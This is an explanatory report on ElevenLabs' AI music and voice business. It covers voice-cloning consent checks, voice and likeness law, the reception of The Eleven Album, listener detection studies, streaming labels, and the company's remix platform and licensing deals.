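A company needs a signed agreement to use Caine's voice through the marketplace. ElevenLabs also sells a tool that clones voices from recordings users upload. If people can use that tool to copy famous voices without permission, the marketplace is worth less to rights holders.

In March 2025 the American non-profit Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which found that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The four were ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. Their main check was a box users ticked to declare that the speaker had given permission. ElevenLabs also charged $5, which would do little to deter a fraudster. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had made misuse harder, though not impossible.

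When NBC News raised the finding in its report on the album, Dustin Blank, who leads partnerships at ElevenLabs, replied that users of the more advanced Professional Voice Cloning tool must read a text aloud within a set time. Software then compares the reading with the uploaded samples. ElevenLabs calls this test Voice CAPTCHA and writes a new script each time so that an old recording will not pass. The test is a stronger check than a tick-box because it should stop someone from uploading another person's speech, though a determined attacker might still get through with software that changes their voice as they speak.

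Blank's reply did not resolve the criticism, since Consumer Reports had evidently found a way to clone a voice that required only the tick-box. ElevenLabs' current safety page, *Safety*, mentions technological verification only for the professional tool. The company's 2026 blog post *Strengthening and protecting elections* describes Voice CAPTCHA but does not name the tools that use it, so it is unclear whether someone making a quick clone has to pass it.

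For celebrities, the more relevant safeguard is No-Go Voices, which compares uploaded samples with a list of politicians, performers and other well-known people and is meant to block matches. It also serves ElevenLabs' business by keeping free copies of Caine's voice off the platform where the company sells licensed ones. The company acknowledges that no safety system is perfect, but neither its safety page nor its election post gives a success rate.

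In an April 2026 letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked ElevenLabs' chief executive how many attempts to clone a blocked voice the company had detected, how many it had stopped in time, and how it verifies consent. Her examples of harm were mostly frauds. In one, a New York man took about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families who believed their relatives were in trouble, and victims said the callers had used AI to mimic a relative's voice. Hassan did not attribute that case to ElevenLabs' software. It illustrates a limit that PYMNTS also points out, which is that a licensing service protects only the people who join it. A list of famous voices doesn't protect people who aren't famous.

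Watermarks can help identify generated audio after it is made. ElevenLabs told Consumer Reports that it was adding signed data about a file's origin under the C2PA industry standard, but anyone can strip this data by converting the file. In 2026 the company also began using SynthID, a Google DeepMind watermark that hides an inaudible pattern in the sound itself. Fletcher's post on the company's blog, *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, says the pattern survives trimming, compression and changes of speed. ElevenLabs started with speech generated by free users, planned to cover all its audio within weeks, and offers the public a free detector. Fletcher describes the detection rate as high and false alarms as low, but gives no numbers.

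A positive result would show that ElevenLabs' software made a recording, but not that the speaker agreed to it. An approved advertisement and a clone that the filters missed could carry the same kind of mark. ElevenLabs says it can trace output to the account that produced it, which would help distinguish them. A copy made with another company's software would carry no ElevenLabs mark.

The new detector probably cannot determine who is speaking on The Eleven Album, because the songs appear to predate SynthID. Since 2023, ElevenLabs has also offered a free speech classifier that checks recordings for traces of its models. Anyone can run Garfunkel's "Authorship" through it, but the generated piano could make the result less reliable.

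### The law behind the licence

Marketplace customers pay mainly for permission under the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. In the United States, this right comes from state law and covers names, pictures and, in many states, voices. Imitating a voice can violate it even if no recording is copied. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford over a car advertisement in which one of her former backing singers imitated her. The court held that advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A synthetic imitation in an advertisement raises the same issue.

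Style has much less protection. The singer Tom Waits won a similar case against the snack maker Frito-Lay in 1992, but even his lawyer accepted that others could use his style. An advertiser therefore needs no licence to commission a gentle folk duet that recalls Simon & Garfunkel, provided the duet copies no song and imitates neither singer's voice. This makes a licence for "musical identity" an odd product, since its value would lie more in the artist's name, endorsement and cooperation than in the style.

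States also differ in how long they protect a person's identity after death. California protects it for 70 years and Indiana, where CMG Worldwide is based, for 100. Twain died in 1910, so even Indiana's term had expired before the marketplace opened, and probably no one in the United States could have stopped an advertiser from using an invented Twain voice. Britain has no general right of publicity, so Caine has narrower claims there, such as one against an advertisement that falsely implies he endorsed a product.

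Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security), in force since July 2024, was written with AI in mind. It added voices to a 1984 statute that had protected names and likenesses, and it covers simulated voices as well as real ones if listeners can readily identify the person. It also applies to companies that distribute a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. That clause probably doesn't cover a general cloning service like ElevenLabs', because it has many lawful uses, but it might cover a site that offered only unlicensed celebrity voices.

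The United States had no equivalent national right in June 2026, when the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the NO FAKES Act. The bill would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, 2026). Representative Salazar's office said the sponsors had revised the bill in May to strengthen its free-speech protections and exempt libraries, archives and research institutions.

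Despite those changes and the unanimous vote, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade group, opposed the bill. NetChoice argued that platforms facing large penalties would remove lawful parody and commentary to be safe. Supporters, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, answer that performers need protection against replicas they never approved.

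Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, a digest of press coverage, reports that the bill sets a maximum penalty of $750,000 and limits replica licences to ten years. That limit would affect the marketplace, where the parties now decide how long a licence lasts. The bill would also override future state laws on digital replicas, as Piracy Monitor notes, which suggests that Tennessee's existing act would survive. After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full Senate and the House and get the president's signature. If that does not happen before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the bill lapses.

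## How critics and listeners received the album

The Eleven Album got plenty of news coverage but very few reviews. Most articles were about Minnelli's song and whether the voice on it was real. Mashable seems to have published the only review that covered several tracks (four of the thirteen).

### The reviews

Mashable's reviewer expected a Broadway-style show tune from Minnelli but heard an "obnoxiously generic EDM song". The reviewer thought the producers were trying to copy "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 dance hit by the duo Duck Sauce, and fell far short. The comparison makes sense because that record also puts a few spoken words (Streisand's name) over a repetitive dance track.

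The review dismissed KondZilla's "She got that fire" and Kai's "Uno, Dos, Tres" as "painfully derivative", a problem it called common in AI-generated music. KondZilla had spoken of translating the aesthetics of Brazilian funk into an English-language track. If a critic heard only a derivative song, little of the funk can have come through, at least to listeners who don't know the genre.

The reviewer was more favorable about Demitri Lerios's instrumental, and thought that someone who heard it in a film would probably not guess that AI had helped to make it. This was praise for the track's realism, and the review did not say whether the music was good. The reviewer also admitted to finding AI music "quite soulless" in general, which makes the dislike of the other three tracks less surprising and the concession about Lerios more believable.

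In The Verge, Weatherbed criticized ElevenLabs' motives rather than individual songs. Weatherbed also called the album a "mishmash" of genres and spoken word from 13 artists, "which feels like a missed opportunity", probably a joke about the title, since an album called Eleven could have had eleven artists.

The friendliest coverage came from DNA Magazine, an Australian magazine for LGBTQIA+ readers. "We love a legend who embraces the future," it wrote of Minnelli, and it took Garfunkel's involvement as proof that curiosity has no age limit. It praised the two singers for trying something new but said little about the music beyond mentioning a heavy, synthesised beat. American Songwriter's *Liza Minnelli Uses AI To Release Her First New Song* was also sympathetic, saying that the technology highlighted Minnelli's voice instead of duplicating it.

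The rest of the music press covered the release as news. Consequence gave no opinion of the songs. Far Out's *Liza Minnelli’s first music in 13 years is an AI dance track* expressed surprise at her change of direction and described the song as made entirely by AI, although it also mentioned her spoken lines. eWeek described Garfunkel's "Authorship" but did not evaluate it. Apparently no one reviewed Emily Falvey's song, the clearest case of a songwriter using the model as a tool.

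### What Minnelli's fans objected to

Remind Magazine's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song* collected replies to Minnelli's Instagram post about the single. The singer Paula Abdul sent love and congratulations. One fan loved the song and thanked Minnelli for using her own voice, and another called the release bold and forward-thinking.

The critical replies were mostly about jobs. Minnelli had told fans that AI made only the arrangement, which addressed suspicions that her voice had been cloned, but several objected to the AI arrangement itself. "Why are you replacing others with algorithms?" one asked, pointing out that she was not the only artist involved in making her songs. Others wrote that plenty of talented arrangers were available, or blamed her team.

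A few people criticised the music. Soap Central's *The shout outs are all mine* quotes a fan who accepted that the voice was probably Minnelli's, but called the rest "drivel" and found it nothing like her work with the Pet Shop Boys. One supporter quoted in the same article had not yet heard the song.

These comments can't show how opinion divided overall, because journalists picked them from replies by people who already followed Minnelli, and nobody counted the two sides. Coleman wrote more cautiously in Entertainment Weekly that the link with ElevenLabs had "somewhat dampened" the excitement for some fans.

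### The charge that the album is an advertisement

Mashable mainly complained that the album felt more like an advertisement for Eleven Music than real musical expression, and that this undercut whatever artistic value it had. Weatherbed also treated the album as marketing and described it as ElevenLabs' latest attempt to distance itself from ethical concerns about AI music.

ElevenLabs' announcement supports the first half of Mashable's complaint. After describing the songs, ElevenLabs included sections on licensing through the Iconic Marketplace and on its deals with Kobalt and Merlin, as well as a list of the model's features. The press contact was Dustin Blank, the head of partnerships. eWeek, which was much less hostile than Mashable, also called the album a public demonstration, though of what "artist-approved" AI music could look like.

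ElevenLabs presents the album as a demonstration of a tool that artists control. It wrote that the tracks showed new possibilities "without compromising human artistry". In its blog post, it added that the model had been a "creative spark" for some artists and had helped others rethink how they work. Minnelli said the project respected "the artist's choices", and Falvey called writing her song "joyful and empowering". According to Art Garfunkel's website, artists and their representatives worked closely with ElevenLabs on pieces that respected each artist's musical identity.

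These statements all came out with the album, before the reviews, and ElevenLabs released most of them. They may be sincere, but a company would not quote unhappy collaborators in a press release. Few acts gave statements, and only Falvey described a working method clearly enough for readers to judge who was in control.

The second half of Mashable's complaint, that The Eleven Album is promotional, is weaker because a song can be an advertisement and still be good, or at least popular. "I'd Like to Teach the World to Sing" began as a Coca-Cola commercial in 1971, and the New Seekers' version reached number one in Britain a few months later. Mashable's remarks about how the songs sound are better evidence of what is wrong with them than the album's promotional purpose.

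### Bateman's chef and the replies to her

Justine Bateman also argued in the Mashable interview that people who use generative AI are not making art. She compared them to someone who takes three meals by great chefs, mashes them together by hand and moulds the result into the shape of a chicken breast, and asked, "Did you cook that? And are you a chef?"

The comparison contains two objections, that the ingredients are other people's work and that mashing and moulding them takes too little skill to count as cooking. Licences address only the first, because even if all three chefs had agreed and been paid, the person who mashed their food would not have cooked it.

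Bateman's comparison fits sampling better than it fits music models, which do not normally paste together pieces of existing songs. Many critics regard sampling as an art, and DJ Shadow's 1996 album *Endtroducing.....*, made almost entirely from samples, is among the most admired records of its decade. So using other people's finished work cannot be enough to disqualify a musician. But DJ Shadow chose and placed each fragment himself, which a person who types one prompt does not do.

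Feinstein answered that creators still make the final choices. The composer Laurie Spiegel, who did not take part in the album, gave a more searching answer. In the 1970s, when people often accused her of dehumanising music, Spiegel studied the harmonies of Bach's chorales and wrote a program to generate similar chord progressions. In Science Friday's *AI Music Is On The Charts. Where Does It Go From Here?* (2026), she said that prompt writing is "at the very first stage of becoming an art form". She compared it to writing notes on paper, which is also an indirect way of making music.

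Spiegel did not think prompting was equal to playing an instrument, because a musician can respond to a feeling from moment to moment, while someone prompting has to wait for a result they did not expect. She called the current systems "non-interactive generative parrots" that do not understand music as people do. Her own early work also differs from most prompting because she wrote the rules her program followed.

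Her argument is the strongest reply to Bateman because it allows for degrees of skill. It implies that a musician can use a model well or badly, and that a more responsive model would leave more room for skill. Bateman's objection is persuasive when someone types a sentence and releases the first result, but it hardly applies to Falvey, who wrote a song over a generated backing. Minnelli's track is somewhere in between, depending on how much editing its unnamed producers did.

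Many professionals seem to have decided that using AI is acceptable. Kristin Robinson, who covers AI for Billboard, told Science Friday that a "shocking number" of songwriters and producers had told her, mostly off the record, that they used Suno in their sessions. Their reluctance to be quoted suggests they expect other musicians, or their fans, to side with Bateman.

### Whether listeners can hear the difference

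Mashable's reviewer already knew that AI had helped make Lerios's instrumental, so the remark about it passing for human work was a guess about how other listeners would hear it. Two listening tests from 2025 make that guess plausible, though neither used music from Eleven Music.

The better-known test is by the French streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, who surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that participants heard two AI songs and one human song without being told which was which, and that 97% could not tell the difference. That figure is odd because only 3% got all three songs right, whereas 12.5% would have done so by tossing a coin for each song. The particular songs may have been misleading, or many participants may have answered that they didn't know. The test shows that AI songs can fool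 people, but it does not establish 97% as a general rate. Deezer also sells software that detects AI music, so it benefits if people believe they can't detect it themselves.

Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a smaller but more informative experiment. They paired AI songs that Suno users had shared on Reddit with songs by independent musicians from a collection that predates Suno. Each participant heard four pairs and said which song, if either, was AI-generated. A fifth pair, included as an attention check, set the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony against an AI song whose lyrics say it is not human. Excluding people who failed this check or already knew any of the songs left 308 participants and 1,232 answers.

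| Type of pair | Correct when the listener picked one song |
|---|---|
| Two songs chosen at random | 53%, no better than chance |
| Two similar songs in the same genre | 66% |
| Similar songs with lyrics | 75% |
| All pairs | 60% |

These rates exclude the 43% of answers that were "both", "neither" or "can't tell", all of which were wrong. When those answers are included, listeners were right about a third of the time.

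People did better when the two songs were alike, probably because differences in the singing or the sound quality stand out more when the style is the same. Older listeners did worse. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a correct answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for more than ten years as for those who had played for less than a year. Knowing something about AI music multiplied the odds by about 2.4.

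Participants mentioned vocals more than anything else when explaining their answers. Lerios's track has no vocals, so its listeners don't have that clue. A film audience would also be watching the picture, with nothing to compare the music to. Mashable's remark is therefore probably right for most listeners, but less so for experienced musicians with good headphones. Robinson said the main giveaway was a slight scratchiness in the sound, which phone speakers hide.

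Whether listeners can tell that a song is AI-made is a separate question from whether they enjoy it. Figueiredo and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Grötschla and colleagues, in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to comparable songs by independent artists. So the poor reviews of Minnelli's and KondZilla's tracks do not mean that listeners would dislike those tracks in a blind test.

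### Plays and chart positions

No press coverage of The Eleven Album reports Spotify or YouTube play counts for its tracks or confirms a chart entry. DNA Magazine wrote that Minnelli was "back on the charts" but did not name a chart, and the phrase may have meant only that she had a new single. ElevenLabs claimed 400,000 monthly listeners for Angelbaby, but that figure covered all of Angelbaby's music and predated the album.

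Other AI acts had already drawn large audiences by then. NBC News reported that The Velvet Sundown, a band that turned out to be AI-generated, got more than a million Spotify plays in the summer of 2025. *AI-generated track hits number one in Billboard US singles chart* (Townsend, 2025) reported that "Walk My Walk" by the AI artist Breaking Rust got over three million Spotify streams in less than a month. The song also topped Billboard's chart of country download sales, but few people still buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with relatively few sales.

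ElevenLabs would have had good reason to publicise numbers like these if its album had reached them. Its silence is only weak evidence of a modest audience, because the artists released the tracks themselves and the company may have left them to publicise any figures.

### How streaming services label AI music

Listeners who can't hear the difference depend on labels, and the services disagree about what to label and who should decide.

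| Label | Introduced | What it marks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | June 2025 | Fully AI-generated music | Deezer, with detection software |
| Apple Music's Transparency Tags | March 2026 | AI in a substantial part of a recording or its lyrics, among other things | Record labels and distributors |
| Spotify's AI credits | April 2026, as a test | AI in a particular role, such as vocals or production | Artists, through their distributors |
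| Spotify's AI Persona badge | September 2026 | An artist profile that does not represent a real person | The profile's owner or Spotify |

Nobody has reported whether the album's tracks carry any of these labels. Spotify's AI credits would suit them best because they label vocals and instruments separately. But the tracks came out about three months before the credits did, and Spotify does not require distributors to update older music. The credits are also optional and appear only on mobile devices. Spotify warned in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify to show AI tags in Song Credits* that a track without one may still contain AI. The lack of an AI credit on "Authorship" would therefore not show whether AI was used for Garfunkel's vocals.

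The AI Persona badge could apply to Kai and Angelbaby. Spotify bases it on whether an artist's name, identity or image seems to come from generative AI, not on how the music was made, according to NPR's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026). Kai could get one even if a person produced all the music, while Minnelli would not, even though AI made most of what listeners hear on her track. Angelbaby is a harder case because the rabbit's image dates from 2021 and human artists animated it. Listeners can also flag songs as AI-generated and stop Spotify from recommending them, according to Carman (2026) in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*.

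Deezer uses software to look for traces that music generators leave in the sound, rather than relying on artists to be honest about using AI. It keeps the tracks it detects out of its recommendations and its own playlists. It plans to let users hide them from search results by the end of 2026, and 45% of the streaming users in the Ipsos survey said they would like to do so. Deezer's tag covers only fully generated music, so some of the album could escape it if a real vocal is enough to exempt a track. Deezer names Suno, Udio and Riffusion among the generators it can detect, but not Eleven Music, although it says the software can increasingly recognise music from generators that Deezer has not studied.

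In October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or about one a second, up from about 75,000 a day in April. These tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3% of streams. Wendel wrote that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had inflated the plays to collect royalties. If the same rate held in 2026, real listeners' plays of these tracks would make up as little as 0.15 to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

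The gap between uploads and streams exists partly because new uploads compete with decades of popular music. Most new songs by people get very few plays too. Deezer also makes AI tracks harder to find by not recommending them. The Eleven Album had famous names and a week of press coverage, which almost none of those 90,000 daily tracks have, but the coverage does not show how many people listened as a result.

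## The second album, the remix platform and the Universal deal

ElevenLabs released Eleven Album Vol. 2 on 29 April 2026, a little over three months after the first album. It has eight tracks and seven acts, none of them household names: Danger Twins, Justin Love, Kes, Lei Swan, Poison Ivory, Stefano and Skye Louise. One act may have made two tracks. The executive producer was Roahn "Firstborn" Hylton, who has worked with Nicki Minaj, Ariana Grande, Ne-Yo and Flo Rida.

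Music Business Worldwide described the second album as a turn towards songwriters and producers who had worked behind the scenes on major records. Judging by the biographies on ElevenLabs' album page, that description fits three of the seven. Kes has credits with Rihanna, Dr. Dre and Janet Jackson. Danger Twins is a project of Amy Stroup, a Nashville songwriter whose music has appeared in *Grey's Anatomy* and more than 30 other film and television productions. Justin Love is a Grammy-winning songwriter, though the page also credits him with "H.E.R.'s Album of the Year", a Grammy that the singer H.E.R. has been nominated for but has not won. The page describes most of the others as performers.

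In a statement for the launch, Hylton said, "Real artists made these songs, and real singers performed the vocals." He may have been responding to the suspicion that met Minnelli's single. His description would not have fit the whole first album, which had two virtual artists and, according to Billboard, some wholly generated songs and some soundalikes.

His statement rules out synthetic lead vocals but doesn't specify what the model did. If the singing is human, Eleven Music presumably supplied some or all of the backing, which would put these acts in the same legal position as Emily Falvey on the first album. Hylton also said the platform was designed to keep ownership with artists and writers, though that may not extend to AI-generated backing.

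### How a listener remixes a song

ElevenLabs made Vol. 2 for ElevenMusic, its app and streaming platform, which runs on the Eleven Music model. The iPhone version came out on 1 April. Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs launches ElevenMusic iOS app, taking on Suno and Udio on mobile* reported that free users could generate seven songs a day, and that a $9.99 monthly subscription raised the limit to 500 a month.

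The full launch came four weeks later, on the same day as the album. ElevenLabs wrote in *Introducing ElevenMusic* that over 4,000 independent and emerging artists were "already creating on the platform", which could include people who had only typed prompts into the app. The AI Musicpreneur's *ElevenMusic*, a review on a site about AI music tools, instead gives 4,000 as the number of tracks in the discovery feed. If both figures are right, the average artist had about one track there.

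A listener can press the Remix button on a Danger Twins song and ask for a change of genre or tempo, or for a looser reinterpretation. The model then produces a new track, which the listener can publish on their profile. In the April app, listeners made the request with a text prompt, and each remix counted toward the daily limit on generations.

ElevenLabs has not explained what happens to the original singer's voice in a remix. Software could keep the singer's performance by separating the vocal from the song and generating a new backing around it. Or the model could regenerate the whole track, including the vocal, in which case the remix would not contain a performance by one of Hylton's "real singers." Billboard reported that the platform carried both albums at launch, but ElevenLabs described only Vol. 2 as made for remixing. If the platform regenerates vocals, a remix of Minnelli's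 track could contain an imitation of the voice she said she would not let ElevenLabs clone.

In August, after the app's launch, ElevenLabs added Composer, which regenerates one section of a song and lets the user compare takes, and Muse, a chatbot that helps with writing. On 11 September it gave free users five lossless downloads a day (files that keep all the detail of the generated sound) and subscribers 400 a month. Subscribers previously got ten high-quality downloads a month, according to The AI Musicpreneur.

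ElevenMusic blocks downloads of tracks that "reference other artists' songs", according to *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026). Users can therefore take their original songs to other services, but not their remixes of other people's songs. This protects the original artists from having remixes sold elsewhere. It also means that any income from a remix depends on what ElevenLabs pays.

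### What the original artist earns

In its launch post, ElevenLabs promised that artists could publish songs or remixes and "earn when their music resonates", but gave no rate. Earnings depend on listener engagement, eligibility thresholds and the platform's revenue, according to a footnote that refers readers to separate royalty terms.

According to The AI Musicpreneur, artists need a paid subscription, 11,000 lifetime streams on the platform and 50 followers to receive a share based on total platform streams. The site has a commercial relationship with ElevenLabs, which it disclosed in *You can now earn from AI music legally*, a newsletter issue that ElevenMusic sponsored. That probably makes it well informed about the rules and less likely to criticise them.

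The simplest version of such a scheme divides a pool of money among artists according to their share of streams, as Spotify's does. If the pool were $50,000 for a month with 20 million streams, an artist with 40,000 streams would get $100. These numbers are invented, because neither the launch post nor the review gives the size of the pool or the share of revenue that goes into it.

This kind of division also leaves out payments for remixes, which matter most on a remix platform. Suppose a listener's remix of a Danger Twins song gets 10,000 streams, worth $25 at the same invented rate. Stroup might receive all, half or none of it, depending on how ElevenLabs splits the money between the remixer and the original artist. The launch post does not explain the split and is equally vague about credit. ElevenLabs told Music Business Worldwide that its model "prioritizes artist rights, attribution,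 and community", but did not describe how the original song is credited on a remix.

The thresholds are hard on small acts. Spotify requires 1,000 streams of a recording in twelve months and charges artists nothing to qualify. On ElevenMusic, an artist needs 11,000 streams before earning anything, which would be worth $44 at a typical Spotify rate of $0.004 per stream. A subscription costs about $96 a year, so at that rate an artist would need another 24,000 streams a year to cover it. The AI Musicpreneur defends the stream requirement as a way to stop spam farms, which is reasonable given how much streaming of AI music is fraudulent. The acts on Vol. 2 may have better terms under separate contracts.

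Spotify and other services paid the streaming income from the first album, and ElevenLabs left all of it to the artists. On ElevenMusic, ElevenLabs runs the service, collects the subscriptions and decides who qualifies. This gives it a reason to find listeners for the artists, which it lacked when it made a playlist on another company's platform. But the artists' income also depends on rules that ElevenLabs can change.

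ElevenLabs has published a payment rate for creators on its Music Marketplace, but that rate does not apply to streams or remixes on ElevenMusic. The Music Marketplace, which opened in March 2026, lets people sell licences to songs they made with Eleven Music. It is separate from the Iconic Marketplace for famous voices. According to ElevenLabs' *Music Marketplace*, creators' earnings start at 25% of the purchase price, so a $20 sale at that rate would bring in $5 before fees and taxes. Buyers may remix what they buy, but a remix keeps the usage limits of the original licence.

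### Believe's licence and its block on unlicensed tracks

The day after the full launch, the French music company Believe announced a licensing agreement with ElevenLabs. Believe distributes recordings for independent artists and labels and owns TuneCore, which musicians without a label use to put their songs on streaming services.

Believe also announced at the same time that it and TuneCore would automatically block tracks made partly or fully with unlicensed AI generators, which it called "pirate studios". Its chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, told Music Business Worldwide that its detection software was "99% reliable" and could identify which model was used on a track. That figure could mean that the software wrongly flags 1% of human-made tracks, or 1,000 in every 100,000. It could also mean that the software misses 1% of AI tracks, in which case the harm to human musicians could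 be much smaller.

The block made a licence valuable for distributing songs, which had little to do with training data. A musician could release a song made with Eleven Music through TuneCore, but TuneCore would reject one made with Suno. Udio, which signed with Believe at the same time as ElevenLabs, got the same advantage.

Suno was shut out for only a few months. On 8 September, Believe (2026) announced a deal that would make tracks from Suno's new licensed model eligible for distribution. Believe's artists can choose whether Suno uses their music in its new products. Songs from Suno's older models presumably remain blocked, so Believe seems to base its decisions on the model that made a track rather than the company that owns the model.

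### The terms of the Universal agreement

Two days later, on 10 September 2026, ElevenLabs announced its first agreement with a major label. Universal's version of the statement, *UNIVERSAL MUSIC GROUP AND ELEVENLABS ANNOUNCE MULTI-YEAR STRATEGIC AGREEMENT* (Hinkle, 2026), is nearly identical to ElevenLabs' version. The deal combines a multi-year licence with joint development of audio products for artists and songwriters.

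Its first product will be a new ElevenLabs platform where fans can make remixes, mashups (combinations of two or more songs) and new interpretations, using only music from artists and songwriters who take part. The companies also promise "personalized vocal experiences" without defining them. These might let a fan sing a verse in their own voice, or hear an artist's cloned voice sing a birthday message. The birthday message would require permission to use the artist's voice as well as the song.

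ElevenLabs (2026) said that the platform would be separate from ElevenMusic and from the version of its model that developers use. Mulliner added the next day that the agreement was also separate from version 2.5 of the model. Users of ElevenMusic therefore cannot assume that they may remix Universal's songs there, or that the current model was trained on them.

The announcement describes ElevenMusic as an app for "generating and editing original songs" and omits remixing, its main selling point in April. The companies may have wanted to keep the two products distinct. ElevenLabs kept the feature, and *ElevenMusic vs. music in ElevenCreative* (White, 2026) still listed remixes of independent artists' tracks in late November.

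Neither company announced a price, a royalty rate or a list of participating artists. In a statement, Staniszewski, ElevenLabs' chief executive, said they would ensure fair compensation but did not say who decides what is fair. It is also unclear whether fans will be able to download their remixes.

ArtistDirect reported in September that the platform had neither a name nor a release date. The companies described it as "now in development", although the headline of Angelo (2026), *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, suggests it was already open. No launch date had emerged by early December. White's guide to ElevenLabs' music products, last updated on 30 November, does not mention the platform.

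### Whether the first album helped bring about the deals

ElevenLabs' deals followed the album, but its competitors were making similar deals in the same months.

| Date | ElevenLabs | Other AI and streaming companies |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Launches Eleven Music; announces Kobalt and Merlin licences | |
| Late 2025 | Opens the Iconic Marketplace | Universal and Warner settle with Udio; Warner settles with Suno |
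| January 2026 | Releases The Eleven Album | |
| March and April 2026 | Opens the Music Marketplace and ElevenMusic; releases Vol. 2; signs with Believe | Udio signs with Believe |
| August 2026 | Adds Composer and Muse to ElevenMusic | Suno signs with BMG |
| September 2026 | Signs with Universal | Suno signs with Believe and releases models made with Warner and BMG |
| October 2026 | | Spotify licenses Believe's music for AI remixes |

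Udio, the most useful comparison, reached agreements with both Universal and Believe without a celebrity album, and after Universal had sued it. So an AI company did not need anything like The Eleven Album to get either deal. Universal had also licensed music to Spotify, Nvidia and Klay.

Other companies were also pursuing AI remixes. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) described opt-in products built around artists as the next stage of Suno's partnerships, and reported that the singer Ali Gatie already let fans change the lyrics and production style of his songs on Suno. In October, Hypebot's *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify’s AI Remix Tool* (2026) reported that Spotify would pay participating artists royalties from fans' AI remixes and covers.

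Angelo suggests that the labels have a simpler motive, since licences turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers. Labels may also hope that fans who play with the technology will find it less alarming. Both reasons would have applied to ElevenLabs even without the album.

The album could still have made ElevenLabs a more attractive partner. Well-known performers had agreed to appear next to the company's name, and one of them publicly defended the project when her fans objected. A label that has to persuade its own artists to opt in might value that. But the Universal announcement does not mention either album, and no executive from Universal or Believe is on record crediting them.

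The connection with ElevenMusic is closer, since ElevenLabs launched the platform with a sequel to the album. Still, the first album may have been an early part of the plan for the platform rather than the reason for it. The App Store listed the app as a coming release for several weeks before 1 April, so ElevenLabs was probably building it by the time the album came out, or soon afterwards. In August 2025 Kobalt had told its songwriters to expect a library of background music for brands. By April ElevenLabs was trying to attract ordinary music fans, and an album with Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel would have been a sensible way to start doing that.
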